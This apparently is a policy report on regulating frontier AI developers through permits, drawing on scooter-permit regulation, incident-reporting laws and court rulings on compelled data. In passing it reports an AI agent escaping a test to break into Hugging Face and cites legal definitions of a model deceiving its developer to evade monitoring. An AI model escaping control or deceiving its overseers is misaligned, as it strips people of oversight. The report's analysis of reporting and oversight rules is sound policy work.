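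### What developers have published

In September 2025, OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT that used automated classifiers to sort messages by topic. By mid-2025, more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to paid work. Anthropic has regularly published figures since February 2025 on the kinds of work people do with Claude. Both companies also describe selected cases of misuse, such as fraud and propaganda campaigns, but readers cannot tell from these how common misuse is.

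Until 2026, developers generally chose which questions to study about how people used their models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how three outside groups studied their own questions through Clio, the company's analysis tool. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May without seeing any of them. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo.

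The pilot is the closest thing so far to a regulator setting questions for a developer. Anthropic could review the findings for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude, but otherwise had no say in them. It withheld or edited less than 5 percent of the categories in each study, but most of these described how users had got around its safeguards, the information a regulator would most want to see.

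Using this method in a permit would raise problems of speed and reliability. The partnerships began in February and Anthropic published the first results in August, so a study took about as long as a six-month permit would last. The answers also depend heavily on how a question is worded, and researchers who cannot read the conversations have trouble noticing a badly worded one. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one every time. Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading results. The appendix also says that the published accuracy figures apply only to topics, because nobody had tested Clio's judgments of how Claude behaved or how users felt.

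### What the law already requires

California, New York and the European Union have all adopted reporting rules for frontier developers, mostly about incidents. California's law, SB 53, was the first of its kind in the country, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The EU's reporting rules are in the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a way to comply.

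| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies from** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, for the duty in the AI Act |
| **Incident reports go to** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| **Deadline** | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it occurred | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
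| **Imminent danger to life** | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
| **Other reports to the authority** | Summaries of risks from internal use, every three months or on a schedule the developer sets | The same, but the office must agree to a different schedule | A report on the model's risks and safeguards before it goes on the market |

Both state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All developers of such models must report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the summaries about internal use.

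The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and New York uses the same four:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

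A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

These definitions leave large gaps. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not count. The break-in at Hugging Face in July, when an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test, might not count either. Nobody died, and California would have to decide whether the agent had deceived OpenAI and what the test was designed to provoke. The EU code fits that case better because it sets a separate deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt.

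CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary. But every provider of a general-purpose model that the AI Act classes as a systemic risk must report serious incidents, whether or not it signed the code. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Signatories must also update their reports and keep them for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

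A California report need only give the date of the event, a brief description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Neither California nor New York requires developers to report how many people use a model, what they use it for or how many accounts they have closed. New York might require more later, because its regulator has a broad rulemaking power that California's regulator lacks, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

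Outsiders do not yet know how well incident reporting works in California. The law exempts the reports from public records requests and requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymized summary each year, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, and in August 2026 the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no summaries. New York's first summary is due a year later. California's summaries will combine developers' reports, so they may not show whether one large developer reported nothing. Austin's auditors spotted a problem with scooter collision reports by noticing that kind of gap.

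### Why AI has no equivalent of MDS

Cities could share one data format because they broadly agreed on what a scooter trip was. AI use has no such unit, so a single question and a night of programming by an agent might each count as one session. Anthropic estimates that about 10 percent of Claude conversations cover more than one topic, but Clio, its tool for analyzing usage, puts each conversation in one group.

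Governments agree even less about what counts as harm. CSIS notes that American state laws count mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, while the EU also counts violations of fundamental rights and damage to the environment. Two accurate reports about the same model could therefore list very different numbers of incidents.

Developers also do not hold the same data for every customer. Anthropic left business and API customers out of its original Clio study and the 2026 pilot, and it has agreed not to retain data from some organizations. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT covered only consumer accounts. A regulator with data like this would know much more about consumer uses, such as homework and recipes, than about the work companies automate with AI.

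When an agent acts through other companies' systems, the record of what it did is split among them. Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on a frontier model bought through a cloud provider, and the agent makes fraudulent bookings on an airline's website. The cloud provider may hold the model's logs, the travel company knows the customer, and the airline notices the fraud. The developer may see none of this, yet under the New York law only the developer would have to report a critical incident because, as DWT explains, companies that host or build on someone else's model do not count as frontier developers.

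Classification errors may be the hardest problem to fix, because serious misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of every 10 million conversations involve planning an attack, and a filter catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 95 real cases and about 100,000 innocent ones. If the developer then cut its false alarms in half, its reported misuse would fall by about half even if its users behaved the same way.

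A regulator could reduce this problem by giving every developer the same set of invented conversations and keeping the correct labels secret. Each developer would run its filters on the conversations and report the results alongside its counts, so the regulator could estimate how many flags were wrong. The regulator would need new conversations for each round, or developers could tune their filters to the test.

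### Proposals for monitoring after release

The most detailed recent proposal is the draft Great American AI Act, a forerunner of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the draft with the state laws. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 15 days to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. This duty would apply even if no one had been hurt, which would close the gap for stolen weights. The draft would also create a confidential channel for reporting catastrophic risks from a large developer's own use of its models. However, it leaves out the state laws' category for models that deceive their developers.

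*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine for collecting reports of harm after a product goes on sale. It argued that existing regulators could often act on these reports without new powers over AI. For instance, a medical regulator might receive reports of dangerous advice about drugs. The report also recommended thresholds that governments could revise, including some based on how many people use a model. California enacted incident reporting three months later, but for a much narrower set of events.

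*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), by Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop, proposes a broader plan in which governments combine data on how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what harm follows. This would deal with the split record in the travel example, since the regulator could ask the cloud provider and the travel company for their records as well as the developer. It would also require many more companies to report, and their combined records would reveal far more than any one company's.

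Under a trial permit, the regulator could reasonably start with the developer, requiring it to report usage volumes every month, usage categories and misuse counts every quarter, and incidents within days. The regulator could demand records from other companies when investigating an incident, instead of collecting them all in advance.

### Checking that the reports are true

Usage volumes are the easiest figures to verify because they can be checked against other records. A developer that hid a third of its paid traffic would also have to hide the revenue, and one that hid free or internal use would have to explain what else it had used its chips for. Auditors already examine large companies' revenue, so the regulator could have them reconcile it with the reported use.

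Inspectors could test other reports much as LADOT tested scooter data, by opening ordinary customer accounts, holding conversations on chosen topics and later checking whether the developer's records included those conversations. If a developer left a random 5 percent of conversations out of its records, a test with 100 conversations would catch at least one omission 99.4 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The test would not catch a developer that left out one large business customer and recorded everyone else. To detect that, inspectors would need the full customer list and the billing records.

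To check categories and misuse counts, inspectors would have to read some real conversations. They could read a few hundred randomly chosen ones on the developer's premises, with names removed, and compare their judgments with the developer's labels. A random sample would contain few cases of serious misuse, so they should also draw some from the conversations that the filters flagged. The developer would have to keep logs long enough for this, perhaps 90 days, and a court could order it to hand over any logs it keeps.

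Lawmakers have disagreed about whether to require outside checks. Drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act required third-party evaluations, but legislators removed the requirement before the bills became law, according to CSIS. The final laws only require large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept a requirement for independent audits in SB 315, which its legislature passed in 2026.

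The Great American AI Act draft would go further by requiring large developers to hire a licensed verification organization within a year of enactment and again every six months. The verifiers would see unredacted documents, and CAISI could order an extra audit after a critical incident. But developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, so a verifier known to be strict might lose business. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the verifiers and charging developers for their work.

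None of these methods is good at finding incidents that a developer has kept quiet. Both state laws let the public report incidents, but the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) requires the office to review only developers' reports and lets it choose whether to review the public's, as California's law does. Outsiders would also rarely know that a model had deceived its developer inside the company.

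Employees are more likely to know. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain staff who tell the authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The RAISE Act has a similar ban on false statements but, according to CSIS, no whistleblower protections.

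## Lawsuits over compelled data

A government that requires companies to hand over data has to be ready to defend the rule in court. In Los Angeles, a scooter company and then a rider sued over the city's demand for a record of every trip, but neither got the rule overturned. In 2026, however, the Supreme Court rejected much of the reasoning that had defeated the rider. That case was about phones, but it also bears on chatbot conversations.

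### Jump holds back its trip data

Uber's subsidiary Jump was one of eight companies in the one-year pilot that Los Angeles began in spring 2019. The eight companies had permits for 36,170 vehicles and an average of 12,800 on the street, according to LADOT (2020).

Soon after Jump started, the city found that some of the required data was missing. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company first blamed a technical problem and promised to fix it over the summer. In July it told the city that it would not send the trip data at all, because of its customers' privacy.

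Los Angeles suspended Jump's permit in October. Uber called this "patently unfair and improper" and threatened to sue, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). It also questioned the city's appeal process, which officials had created only that month. A city spokeswoman replied that every other company with a permit was following the rules. Jump appealed anyway, which let it keep its vehicles on the street until a hearing, according to LAist.

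The hearing officer, David Shapiro, upheld the suspension on February 11, 2020. According to Smart Cities Dive, he found that Uber had offered no evidence that anyone had used the data to identify a rider, though he also saw flaws in the city's case. Uber would have struggled to produce such evidence, because only the city knew what its staff did with the records. KTLA reported that an Uber spokesman argued that combined figures could give the city nearly live information while protecting riders' identities.

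Jump took the dispute to federal court in March 2020, arguing that the rule was an unconstitutional search. Lime took over Jump in May, and the suit ended without a ruling on that argument. Lime already had its own Los Angeles permit and was sending the city the same kind of data.

### A rider sues the city

Two riders, Justin Sanchez and Eric Alejo, sued Los Angeles in June 2020. They relied on the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, a matching clause in California's constitution, and the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which limits how public agencies obtain electronic data. They complained that the city could identify them by matching trips with other information, and could search its stored records for trips they had taken long before. They did not allege that anyone had identified them.

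Judge Dolly Gee of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the suit on two independent grounds before either side could present evidence (*Justin Sanchez, et al. v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation, et al*, 2021).

The first was that the city had not carried out a search. Gee assumed, for the purposes of her ruling, that someone could identify the rider on a trip, but this would reveal only that trip, because the data did not link a person's rides. Sanchez also lost under the third-party doctrine, the rule that people generally have no constitutional privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court developed it in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialed phone numbers. Gee thought that a scooter rider shared data even more knowingly than a bank customer, since the company has to know where the scooter is.

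Her second ground was that any search would have been a reasonable administrative search, meaning an inspection for regulatory rather than criminal purposes. Courts weigh the loss of privacy in such a search against the government's need for it, and often require no warrant. Gee found that the loss was small and that the city's need was substantial, because scooters were blocking sidewalks and the city had to learn how people used them.

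The second ground is weaker than the first. Gee called it "self-evident" that knowing where scooters travel and park would help the city write rules. That is true, but it does not show that the city needed the route of every ride. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2021), which represented seven data privacy and urban planning experts on appeal, objected that the answer depended on facts still in dispute, including whether the city's data contained information from riders' own phones.

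### What the appeals court decided

Sanchez appealed, and in *Sanchez v. LADOT* (2022) three Ninth Circuit judges first considered whether he had standing, meaning an injury real enough to bring to court. The city argued that he feared only future misuse of the data. The judges disagreed because he objected to the collection itself, which was already happening. AI users could use the same reasoning to challenge a data rule as soon as it took effect.

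Sanchez still lost, for four main reasons:

- He chose to share his location each time he rented a scooter. Lyft's privacy policy, which he had attached to his own complaint, warned that the company would give location data to governments when local law required it.
- The data tracked a scooter that belonged to the company and usually went to a new customer after each ride. Someone who rode to work on Friday and met friends on Saturday would probably use two different scooters.
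- Each record covered one short trip, not a person's movements over weeks.
- People can live without rental scooters much more easily than without phones.

The judges explained in a footnote that, because they had found no search, they did not need to decide whether the collection would have been reasonable as an administrative search. They rejected the claim under California's privacy statute because the statute gave Sanchez no right to sue, so they did not decide whether the city had broken that law either.

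In July 2022 the court narrowed its opinion. The first version had dismissed the risk of identification with a line from an earlier case, "an inference is not a search". The amended text, in FindLaw's *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation*, omits that line. The judges instead reasoned that nobody had accused the city of identifying a rider. They did not decide what would happen if it did, or if it shared the data with the police.

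### Chatrie and the location of phones

The leading case on phone location data at the time was *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained records of the cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The Supreme Court held that getting seven days of such records was a search. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine because the records revealed so much about a person's life and because people could avoid creating them only by giving up their phones. The Ninth Circuit decided that scooter data differed on both points.

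The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended *Carpenter*. A man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, and the police had no suspect. They got a warrant for data from Google's Location History, a service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes and could place it within 20 meters. Google and the police then went through three steps:

1. Google gave the police data on 19 phones that had been within 150 meters of the credit union in the hour around the robbery, without names.
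2. The police chose nine of them and received two hours of each phone's movements, again without names.
3. The police chose three, and Google named the users. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

On June 29, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that obtaining this data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion rejected two arguments that closely resemble the ones on which Sanchez had lost.

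The government argued that two hours of data was too little to matter. Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a defense lawyer can be private, and that the Fourth Amendment makes no exception for a few hours of data. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. Kagan replied that nearly everything on a smartphone requires the user to turn something on, and she refused to decide "app-by-app, feature-by-feature" which data the Constitution protects. She wrote that people do not lose their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

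Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote for a different reason. In his view, the location record was Chatrie's own property, even though Google stored it. He would abandon both the third-party doctrine and the reasonable-expectation-of-privacy test.

The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says Chatrie will probably gain nothing, because courts usually admit evidence that police obtained by relying on a warrant in good faith. In 2025, Google had moved Location History onto users' devices, so it can no longer answer such warrants. An AI developer could similarly respond to a data rule by not keeping conversations, unless its permit required it to keep them.

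### Whether the scooter ruling survives

A rider who sued today would have a much better case. People rent scooters with phone apps, which is an ordinary use of a cell phone. The Ninth Circuit emphasized that Sanchez had chosen to share his location and that each trip was short, and *Chatrie* undercuts both points. The lack of names is also less of an obstacle, because the Court treated the police's access to the location data as a search even though Google left names out of the first two steps. The Court told the lower court to examine every step.

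The city's best reply is that scooter records differ from phone records. Kagan described Location History as a personal journal that users could consult and edit, and she stressed that a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. A scooter record describes a company's vehicle, mostly on public streets. Kagan distinguished an older case, in which police had followed a car with a radio beeper, partly because that surveillance was confined to public roads. The Ninth Circuit had compared scooter data to that case. Riders also know that the company is tracking the scooter, whereas Google did not tell people in its prompts how often it would record their location.

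Los Angeles was regulating scooters rather than investigating crimes, which matters more to whether a search is reasonable than to whether it is a search. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a city utility searched homes when it recorded their electricity use every 15 minutes, but upheld the program as reasonable because the city wanted to modernize its power grid and was not looking for crime. A court could treat scooter data the same way. Opponents would argue, as the ACLU of Northern California did in a brief in *Sanchez*, that the exception for administrative searches is too narrow to cover data on individual trips.

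A rule like Los Angeles's would probably survive a new lawsuit, but the city could no longer safely argue that riders had agreed to it by renting a scooter. It would have to justify the data it collected, which would be easy for scooter counts but hard for the route of every ride, since cities can answer most of their questions without trip records. Until the Ninth Circuit reconsiders *Sanchez*, trial judges in the western states must follow it unless they find it clearly conflicts with *Chatrie*.

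### The companies' own rights

A company can object to a demand for data even when its customers cannot, because the Fourth Amendment also protects business records. Los Angeles had learned this when hotels objected to a city ordinance that made them record details such as guests' names, addresses and vehicles, and show the records to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail.

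In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because a hotel had no chance to have a neutral official review a demand before it faced punishment. The Court did not question the city's power to make hotels keep the records. It also refused to add hotels to the list of "closely regulated" industries, which the government may inspect with fewer safeguards. Until then, the Court had listed only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

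An AI regulator could easily meet the *Patel* requirement if its statute let a developer challenge a demand for records before a judge or an independent hearing officer, with no penalty until the challenge was over. The regulator could order the developer to preserve the records in the meantime. Skipping this review on the grounds that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry would be risky, because the industry has had so little regulation.

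A court can also block a demand for data because it is too broad. In 2018 New York City passed a law requiring Airbnb and similar websites to report every month on their listings in the city, including hosts' names and addresses, how often they rented their homes and how much they earned. The city wanted the data to find illegal short-term rentals. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), Judge Paul Engelmayer blocked the law before it took effect. He held that the companies had their own interest in keeping customer records private, both to protect them from competitors and to keep customers' trust. He also held that the city could not demand records on every host every month without any reason to suspect most of them.

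New York City and Airbnb settled in 2020, and the city got regular reports under a narrower law. The law required companies to report quarterly rather than monthly and let them leave out some listings, such as those rented for only a few nights.

The scooter companies had a weaker position than Airbnb because they had accepted the data rules in return for the use of public sidewalks. An AI developer under a permit law would be somewhere between the two. It would also have agreed to the terms, but in return for permission to sell its own product rather than to use public property, so a court might give its agreement less weight.

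### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Usage figures can reveal a developer's costs, its fastest-growing products and its plans. The Supreme Court has treated such trade secrets as property since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data so it could sell pesticides. The Court held that the company could not claim compensation for the disclosure of data it had submitted when the law did not promise secrecy, but that it might have a claim for data submitted under such a promise. A permit law should therefore specify from the start which figures the regulator will publish.

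Advance notice does not always protect a disclosure law in court. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them. The judges did not accept that permission to sell cigarettes in the state was a fair exchange for the ingredient lists. A state that required AI developers to publish their methods would face the same objection, but a requirement to report them confidentially would be easier to defend.

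xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tested these arguments against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It sued in December 2025, claiming that the law took its trade secrets and forced it to speak. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its secrets too vaguely to show that the law threatened them. A company that gave more detail might do better, and the ruling was only a preliminary one.

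The claim about forced speech rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, but they are stricter when a company has to express an opinion.

Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 limit what a state can compel companies to report. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to tell the state how they defined and dealt with hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take positions on politically contested subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online services assess in writing how they might expose children to harmful material.

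A count of closed accounts is a fact, but a requirement to report it becomes harder to defend if the regulator asks how many of those accounts spread "disinformation". A requirement to write risk assessments is easier to challenge, because a developer's judgment on whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent is still an opinion, though a much less political one than a judgment about harmful speech. The regulator could reduce the legal risk by requiring test results and writing the assessment itself.

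### Totals and incident reports

These rules affect the main kinds of AI data very differently.

| Data | Users' main objection | Developer's main objection | Safest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | Little, if the groups are large | Trade secrets | Confidential reports on a fixed schedule |
| Incident reports | A report that names or quotes them | Being made to give opinions | Facts only, with names and messages left out |
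| Conversations | An unreasonable search, and federal law on stored messages | A demand that is too broad | A small sample approved by a judge |

The federal law in the last row is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It restricts when email services, cloud companies and similar providers may give the government their customers' messages or account records. The government can compel disclosure, but must use a procedure ranging from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the information it wants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

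The Act does not clearly cover chatbots, because Congress wrote its definitions for services that carried messages or that stored and processed data for customers. A chatbot probably qualifies because it processes what people send it, but a developer that also uses conversations to train its models might fall outside part of the Act. Regulators should not design a program that depends on that possibility.

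The Act should not prevent a developer from reporting totals, since a monthly count of prompts is not a record about a particular customer. The developer's own objections are also manageable, because usage totals identify nobody, unlike the data on named hosts and their earnings that New York's law covered.

Incident reports need more care because their details may identify a user. A developer can normally explain what went wrong without naming anyone or copying a message. In an emergency, the Act also lets a provider give the government a customer's messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. This exception fits the 24-hour reports that California and New York require when lives are in imminent danger. A company cannot refuse to report by invoking the right against self-incrimination, because only individuals have that right.

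Congress could write a further exception for a federal AI regulator, but a state could not, because federal law overrides state law. California would also have to deal with the privacy statute that Sanchez invoked. He had no right to sue under it, but the state's attorney general has one.

### Access to conversations

As of May 2026, no federal court appeared to have decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot histories, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Chatrie*, decided a month later, points strongly toward protection. Kagan compared location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* predicts that courts are more likely to protect data the more users treat it as theirs and the more it reveals about them. Conversations about an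 illness or a divorce rank high on both measures. They might also satisfy Gorsuch, because under OpenAI's terms users own what they type and what ChatGPT writes back.

Some decisions go the other way. Fallon points to *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches. According to Best Lawyers, a federal judge in Manhattan also ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude. But *Kurtz* came before *Chatrie*, and privilege is separate from privacy and narrower, since many private emails are not privileged.

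Investigators have already used a warrant to get chatbot records. In 2025, federal agents on a child exploitation case knew a suspect only by an online username. He had told an undercover agent he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek. The agents obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who sent that prompt.

A regulator checking compliance with a permit could ask for the looser standard that applies to administrative searches, because it would not be investigating a crime. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that housing inspectors need a warrant if a resident turns them away, but that a judge can issue one based on general standards, such as the age of the buildings in an area, without evidence against that resident. Similarly, a judge could let an AI regulator read a few hundred conversations chosen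 by a published method, even if none of the users were under suspicion.

This approach becomes difficult when the regulator finds evidence of a crime. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled against a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent. The hospital could not rely on the looser standard because police had helped design the program and used the threat of arrest to push women into treatment. A regulator that routinely passed conversations to the police would risk the same ruling. The permit law could instead require the police to get their own warrant, except in an emergency.

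Hiring private auditors might not avoid the Fourth Amendment. As Gorsuch noted in *Chatrie*, the government also conducts a search when it enlists a private party to search on its behalf. If Congress required the verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act to read users' conversations, a court could treat their work as a government search. Having the developer run the regulator's questions through a tool like Clio and report only totals would be safer. A user could still object that the developer had searched the conversations on the government's orders, but the government would have learned nothing about that user.

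### The order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations

Judges have already made OpenAI disclose far more conversations than an inspector would need. The New York Times sued the company in 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. The Times and other publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT's answers reproduced their work. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including many that users had asked it to delete. That duty largely ended in September.

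The publishers wanted 120 million consumer conversations, and OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. It later argued that it should hand over only conversations that matched searches for the publishers' work, because more than 99.99 percent of the sample had nothing to do with the case. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample in November 2025, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

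The judges considered users' privacy but found the safeguards adequate. The sample was small compared with the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI had kept, the company would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted who could see the rest. Stein also reasoned that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. Six months later, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about phone location, though in a case about police searches rather than evidence in a private lawsuit.

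An AI regulator could not rely on this order to demand conversations. The publishers had to show that the logs were relevant to an existing lawsuit and worth the burden of producing them. They did not have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, because they are not the government. They also asked for one sample for one case, whereas a regulator would want new samples for as long as the permit lasted.

The case does show how important it is to remove personal details from the text itself. About 10 percent of the Claude conversations that Anthropic checked contained identifying details. If the rate is the same for ChatGPT, OpenAI had about two million conversations to clean. At that rate, a regulator with a sample of 300 would have about 30, few enough for a person to check each one before an inspector read it.

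## What enforcement achieved

A permit's conditions matter only if a company that breaks them has something to lose. Cities could penalize scooter companies in ways that ranged from ordering them to move one scooter to revoking their permit. San Francisco used mild sanctions thousands of times a year, but severe ones seem to have been rare everywhere.

### From a two-hour order to revocation

Spin's latest permit, which SFMTA extended in June 2026, requires the company to move a badly parked scooter within two hours of a report from the city. The city can also fine Spin for that scooter, bill it for cleanup costs and remove any scooter left in one place for more than seven days. SFMTA can revoke all or part of the permit, after which Spin has five business days to clear the streets. In a safety emergency, the agency can suspend the permit immediately and hold a hearing afterward.

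| Sanction | Where cities used it | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Order to move a scooter | San Francisco | Routine, after complaints and with every citation |
| Fine | San Francisco | 14,539 citations from July 2021 through October 2022 |
| Impoundment | San Francisco, Austin | More than 500 scooters in San Francisco in spring 2018 |
| Smaller fleet | Austin | From 8,200 scooters to 6,700 in 2024 |
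| Suspension | Los Angeles, Auckland | Jump and Lime, both in 2019 |
| Revocation | Auckland, Wellington | Beam in 2024 |

After two of its four scooter companies left for business reasons, Austin limited the number of companies to two and lowered the total number of scooters. This cut was unrelated to the companies' conduct, and such a cut gives a company no reason to behave better. According to the Austin Office of the City Auditor, a city commission complained that the companies received formal notice ten days after the new rules took effect.

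When cities in the table suspended or revoked a permit, they could point to one serious breach, which had little to do with parking. Los Angeles suspended Jump for withholding trip data. Auckland suspended Lime for about a week in February 2019, after a software fault made front wheels lock during rides, and let it return with a fix. Auckland and Wellington removed Beam for hiding extra scooters. Thousands of small parking violations give a city no obvious moment to revoke a permit, and San Francisco's permit sets no number of citations that would trigger revocation.

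Revocation has also become a much less realistic threat in San Francisco. Spin stopped renting scooters there on November 30, 2026, as Maxwell reports in *Spin Ends California Service, Leaving Lime as SF’s Only Rental Scooter Operator* (2026). The permit lets the agency give a revoked company's scooters to another permitted company or to the next-best applicant, but Lime is now the only operator and nobody else applied in 2024. If the city revoked Lime's permit, it would have no rental scooters until it found a new company.

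### San Francisco's citations

In 2022, SFMTA had eight enforcement staff, who were on the street most days of the week. From July 2021 through October 2022, they issued 13,776 citations for bad parking and, starting in March 2022, 763 for bad riding. The city received 9,465 complaints over the same 16 months, during which people took 2.6 million trips. Since there were more citations than complaints, the staff must have found many of the scooters themselves.

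The parking fine rose from $100 to $150 in March 2022. The riding fine rose from $150 to $200 in September and then to $500 in November. The agency reported collecting $4,113,900 for bad parking, but 13,776 citations at the higher rate of $150 come to only $2,066,400, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

From the end of 2023 to early May 2026, the agency issued 16,950 parking citations to Lime and 7,150 to Spin, according to figures KQED took from the agency's dashboard. The total of 24,100 is about 860 a month, the same as in 2021 and 2022. Yet Axios' *Where SF Lime scooter rides end up most* (2026) reports that Lime's ridership more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. The number of citations may therefore depend more on how many investigators the city employs than on how people park. The monthly rate may have risen recently, however. Maxwell cites a San Francisco Chronicle report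 from August that permitted scooters and shared bicycles together average 1,000 to 2,000 violations a month.

SFMTA charged Lime and Spin a program fee of $46,990 each for the 2026 fiscal year. Together, the two fees would probably not cover the salary and benefits of one more investigator.

Complaints rose from just over 5,000 in 2024 to more than 11,000 in 2025, according to KQED's analysis of calls and messages to the city's service line. Maxwell attributes them all to Lime, but KQED counted complaints about e-scooters in general. Lime argued that the rise matched its growth in ridership.

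Complaints probably grew somewhat faster than trips, but the coverage doesn't include Spin's ridership for those years, so the total number of trips is uncertain. If total trips doubled, complaints per trip rose by about 10 percent. If Lime had 60 percent of the trips in 2024 and only Lime grew, total trips rose by 60 percent and complaints per trip by more than a third. The comparison is also imperfect because the city had changed its reporting system and some complaints were about private scooters or other devices.

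The agency extended both companies' permits anyway. In June 2026, SFMTA's *Streets Quarterly Update* reported more unsafe riding in the city and, on the same slide, "strong compliance oversight" of the scooter companies. Both can be true, because many people ride their own scooters and other electric devices, over which the agency has no authority. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors noted in a 2025 resolution that enforcement against private scooters on sidewalks depends on the police.

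### What the fines cost per trip

A simple way to judge a fine is to spread it over all the company's trips:

fines per trip = citations × fine ÷ trips

The table applies the later $150 fine to all parking citations from July 2021 through October 2022. This slightly overstates the cost, because the fine was $100 for the first eight months.

| Company | Parking citations per 1,000 trips | Fines per trip |
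|---|---|---|
| Bird (Scoot) | 11.1 | $1.67 |
| Spin | 5.0 | $0.75 |
| Lime | 3.8 | $0.57 |

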